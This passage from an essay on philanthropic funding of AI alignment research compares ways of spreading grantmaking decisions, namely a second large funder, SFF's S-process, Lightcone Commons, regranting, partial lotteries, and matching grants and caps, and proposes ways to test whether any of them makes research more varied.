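In alignment research, AI companies have the money to hire researchers whom Coefficient Giving rejects and to contest findings they dislike, much as the teachers' unions could oppose the education reforms. But the companies are likely to challenge only mistakes that hurt their interests. They have good reason to dispute exaggerated claims about the danger of their models. They have much less reason to question the assumption that technical research can make very capable AI safe to build, which also underlies many of Coefficient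 Giving's grants. If that assumption is wrong, the challenge will probably have to come from people funded by neither the companies nor Coefficient Giving.

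## Trials of other ways to share out grants

A new foundation could fund researchers whom neither Coefficient Giving nor the AI companies support, or an existing donor could let several people with different views decide how to spend the money. Donors have tried some of these arrangements, but they have mostly published information about speed, cost and who got the grants, not whether research became more varied.

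### Two funders or one twice as large

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, asked whether it would be better to have one Coefficient Giving twice as big or two of the current size, and he chose two. Both options provide the same amount of money, so his argument depends on what a second set of decision-makers would add.

Lewars expects people to catch one another's mistakes more reliably in separate organisations than in one. Groups that one funder rejected could apply to the other, and a scandal at one would not stop all the grants. The two could specialise, since a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant need different timetables and checks. He also doubts that any large funder can do much more than double its giving in a year, so money from new AI fortunes might sit unspent. That limit looks too low for a single field, because Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course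 to nearly triple in 2026.

Lewars gives the example of Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have been better. It would have helped the malaria scientists Kochi described only if it had also funded malaria research and had used different advisers.

One objection to Lewars's proposal is that new foundations would hire from the same small pool of people, perhaps by poaching from existing funders. He replies that there is talent elsewhere, including about 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That works for global health, but alignment grantmakers need to judge technical work, which few aid professionals are trained to do. There is a better answer in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. According to the comment, Coefficient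 Giving has hired generalist grantmakers early in their careers, and some of them moved a lot of money within 18 months. Hiring is limited by the number of experienced managers available to supervise them. But beginners may adopt their managers' outlook and so make similar errors. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, two funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent funders.

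Lewars accepts that a new foundation would choose less well at first and lose economies of scale. He treats this as a short-term loss for a long-term gain, but doesn't estimate either. Coefficient Giving has said that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures won't fund some good projects. If so, a newcomer funding opportunities this good could waste half its money and still match those marginal grants. But the figure comes from an appeal to donors and describes opportunities that Coefficient Giving's own staff had found.

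Separate funders may also pay for the same project twice, and Lewars concedes that avoiding this takes effort. A small funder may make the opposite mistake and hold back because it expects Coefficient Giving to pay. A commenter on *When you donate can matter more than where* suggests that the larger funder repay the smaller one. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of the later grant would go back to the small funder to use again.

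### The unilateralist's curse

Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse more seriously than any other objection. If each funder can pay for a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, so adding funders makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project by mistake.

The table shows how this works for five funders who judge independently. The chances in the second column are invented.

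| Project | Chance that each funder approves | One funder decides | Any one of five can pay | Three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 10% | 41% | 1% |
| Good and conventional | 70% | 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Good but unusual | 20% | 20% | 67% | 6% |

Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, and thinks a small number of professional funders would be much safer than hundreds. This isn't very reassuring, because fifteen independent funders would back the harmful project in the table 79% of the time. He also points out that a single funder can make a harmful decision with nobody to dissuade it. He says the original paper on the curse recommends that funders share information and conform to the group's judgement, not that one of them take control.

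Conforming solves the problem of harmful projects, as the last column shows. But it also makes the unusual project less likely to be funded than it would be with one funder, which defeats the purpose of having five. Funders could instead consult one another only about projects that might do serious damage, such as publishing a way to make models more dangerous. They could decide alone about the rest, because most mistaken alignment theories waste money without hurting anyone.

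### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets several independent judgements out of what is mostly one donor's money. Its method is the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes. The main steps are:

1. Groups apply. A standing panel of "speculators" can give them small early grants, and Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
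2. Six to twelve part-time recommenders study the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount.
3. The recommenders discuss their differences and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each of them direct another dollar.
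5. An algorithm has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender's money goes to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
6. The donor can adjust the results.

Suppose that two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $100,000 to give to a theory group and an evaluation group, in steps of $50,000. They value the steps as follows:

| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
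|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory group | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana, evaluation group | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben, theory group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, evaluation group | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the theory group, because she values its first $50,000 at 10 and the evaluation group's at 8. Ben then gives $50,000 to the evaluation group. On her own, Ana would have funded that group next, but Ben has already provided the $50,000 she valued at 8. She values the evaluation group's next $50,000 at 5 and the theory group's at 6, so she gives the theory group a second $50,000. Ben gives his remaining $50,000 to the evaluation group, and each group ends up with $100,000.

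If the algorithm had averaged the two recommenders' values, the evaluation group would have received $150,000 and the theory group $50,000. Taking turns therefore protects a project that one recommender loves and the other thinks worthless. SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

But the donor still decides whose opinion counts. If the donor had given Ben $150,000 and Ana $50,000, the theory group would again have received only $50,000. Recommenders can also gain by hiding their enthusiasm for a project they expect someone else to fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that such gaming is possible but obvious to the other recommenders.

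### What the process has funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks: a general "main" track, one for freedom and one for fairness. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much each track's recommenders gave to each group. Of the 88 grants listed, 33 had support from only one track and nine had support from all three. Recommenders in the freedom track gave $1,002,000 to PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, while those in the main track gave it $12,000.

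These differences overstate how much the recommenders disagreed, because a recommender has less reason to fund a group that somebody else has already funded. Conflicts of interest also affect the differences. MIRI received $1,561,000 from the freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track, but its president was one of the six main-track recommenders, and recommenders can't fund groups where they have a conflict.

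The influence of the donor, Jaan Tallinn, is also visible. SFF had expected recommenders in the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million per track, but they directed $14 million in the freedom track and $1.8 million in the fairness track. Tallinn evidently found some recommenders much more persuasive than others.

SFF has no veto, so it is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk for each person who does so. This warns outsiders about a disputed grant without stopping it. For example, the company Ovelle Bio received $667,000 and has two asterisks.

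In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complains that the curves can misrepresent what people think. One colleague's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the writer objected. This probably improved the grants, but it also shows how discussion can make recommenders' judgements less independent. The writer also says the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, recommenders often relied on AI summaries of the applications, and groups wait five months for a decision. The organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in faster grants that spring.

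The same recommender thinks that SFF's faults come mostly from poor execution. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the method itself with an ordinary foundation, which can move faster, keep track of grantees from year to year and attach conditions to its money. One commenter adds that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and look for people to run it, which is hard for a recommender hired for three months. For anyone worried about manufactured consensus, this weakness is partly an advantage, because S-process recommenders have little power to steer grantees.

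Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software, replied that foundation staff share a reputation and so present a united front to their donor, while recommenders with different worldviews criticise one another. The critic was not convinced, because recommenders also compete to say what the donor wants to hear. Both incentives seem real. Publishing each recommender's initial and final curves would show whether competition for the donor's approval or discussion with colleagues makes their choices more alike.

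### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka launched a version of the S-process open to many donors. He explains in *Lightcone Commons* that anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join, choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own evaluators or pick projects directly. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the amount both would give in proportion to their total budgets, so a donor with twice the other's budget pays two-thirds of it. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

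Splitting costs like this avoids paying twice without requiring donors to agree. Nobody can block another donor's grant, and evaluators can skip applications outside their expertise. Habryka planned to run a round every three months and scheduled the first recommendations for about 23 October 2026.

Having more donors doesn't guarantee more independent evaluators. Habryka selects the evaluators, except any that a donor brings. Of the seven he first named, two were from MIRI and one was Habryka himself. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had also been SFF recommenders in 2025. Evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. They earn 2% of the money they direct, or $40,000 on $2 million. The fee pays them for difficult work, but it also rewards them for recommending what donors already like.

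Mowshowitz worries that new donors will otherwise give to cautious organisations that make correlated mistakes. Lightcone Commons could reduce that risk if donors choose evaluators with different views. But if most donors choose the same two or three well-known people, it could create a new version of the problem.

### Regranting

In regranting, a fund gives individuals their own budgets and lets each of them decide alone which projects to support. In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $150,000 each. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Each person knows a few promising projects that nobody else has noticed, and a single foundation's staff will miss most of them.

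Some of the early grants fit this argument. In October 2023 Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long founded Eleos AI a year later and raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Good Ventures declined to enter this field in 2024, so Becker's small independent budget helped start work that the largest donor didn't want to fund at the time. Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a team led by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, and the team's work became a standard test of dangerous knowledge in AI models.

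Manifund chose these examples itself and doesn't compare them with a random sample of its grants or with projects that regrantors rejected. Its main calculation treats the $143,000 that regrantors gave Timaeus as an investment now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme had distributed in total. But that value comes from Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution, which Timaeus had joined. By this measure, the best regrantors are those who best predict what Coefficient Giving will fund, and those who back good work that Coefficient Giving dislikes look like failures.

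Schemes that repay early funders have a similar problem. Lightcone Commons lets donors give selected people budgets for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. This rewards speed and careful judgement, but it also rewards guessing what the main evaluators will approve.

The regrantors may not be very different from existing grantmakers. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and it now wants such people to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. These employees may notice technical projects that a foundation would miss, but they are less likely to fund people who think the companies' whole approach is mistaken.

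### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery leaves some decisions to chance, usually after experts have removed weak proposals. Avin's simulations favoured this approach, and research on peer review gives a practical reason to consider it. Schweiger and colleagues review studies that found little or no agreement among assessors of the same proposal, and little or no link between their scores and later citations. Reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones but struggle to rank the best, in which case drawing lots among the good ones would do little to lower the quality of funded work.

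Competition also takes up a lot of applicants' time. According to the same review, a proposal takes about 25 to 50 days to write, and 10–25% of proposals succeed. Applicants therefore spend a total of 100 to 500 days writing proposals for each project funded. A lottery would reduce this only if funders also asked for shorter applications.

Public and private funders have used lotteries to award research grants in several ways. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Proposals enter the draw if assessors find that they are workable and could transform their field. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation ran a programme for daring ideas in which a jury chose some projects and others were drawn by lot from the remaining proposals it considered fundable. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels can't decide between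 proposals.

Mengyao Liu, Adrian Barnett and colleagues surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants and published the results in 2020. Of the 126 people who replied, a response rate of 39%, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Previous winners were more supportive. Most respondents said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals, so it doesn't seem to have saved much work.

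In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in which every small-grant proposal that passed a quality check entered a draw. It later reported that researchers from ethnic minorities had submitted more applications and received more awards, and that the range of institutions had widened. Because the academy changed the whole scheme at once, other causes could explain some of the increase. Neither its report nor the New Zealand survey shows whether the funded research became more varied in its questions or methods.

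The initial check could matter more than the draw. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are unusual and a funder can afford 20 grants. A draw among all 100 would fund four of the unusual ones on average. If assessors first rejected 15 of the unusual proposals as unconvincing, a draw among the remaining 85 would fund only about one unusual proposal. In a lottery for alignment research, assessors would therefore need to check whether a project is competent and safe, not whether they find its theory plausible.

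### Matching grants and caps

Matching grants and caps are meant to make each group less dependent on a single funder. In SFF's matching programme, the donor promises to add to outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit. A one-to-one pledge of $300,000 pays out in full only if the group raises $300,000 elsewhere. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges. SFF says the programme's aims include diversifying funding and making grantees more independent.

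A match does this only if the outside money is new and comes from someone else. A commenter on Habryka's announcement doubted that much of the matched money was new, and thought it would be odd for a Coefficient Giving grant to unlock Moskovitz's money on another platform. Lightcone Commons' evaluators weigh matching pledges like any other evidence.

Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. More often, grantees set their own limit on the share of their income that comes from Coefficient Giving. If the limit is *c*, a group that raises *x* from other donors can accept at most *xc* / (1 − *c*) from Coefficient Giving. With a 50% limit, it can accept one dollar for each dollar it raises elsewhere. With a 40% limit, a group that raises $600,000 elsewhere can accept only $400,000.

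A cap makes it easier for a group to survive if Coefficient Giving stops funding it, so the group's staff may feel freer to disagree. It also favours groups that are popular with other donors, and an unpopular group with one enthusiastic backer may have to stay small. If the other donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the group gains some financial security but still depends on the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff.

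### Testing for variety

No results from these arrangements show that any of them makes research more varied. The case for a second large funder rests on argument, and the evidence for regranting is a list of successes. Matching and caps have changed how groups raise money, but no one has published a measure of what those groups then study. The S-process comes closest to providing such evidence, because SFF publishes how much each track's recommenders gave to each group, though not what each recommender chose.

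SFF could also test other rules without giving away more money. It already has the recommenders' curves, so it could calculate which groups would have received grants if it had averaged the curves or required a majority, and compare the range of topics with what it funded. This would isolate the effect of the rule, since the applicants and recommenders would be the same.

A lottery could also directly test whether grants change researchers' opinions. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so the funder's selection couldn't explain a later difference in their views. Coefficient Giving could randomly fund half of about 180 borderline applicants and have an independent team survey all of them before the draw and two years later. If the winners' views moved towards the funder's and the losers' didn't, the grants would be the likely cause. The result would apply only to borderline applicants,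 and the test would miss any influence that had reached both groups earlier through courses, reports and friends.
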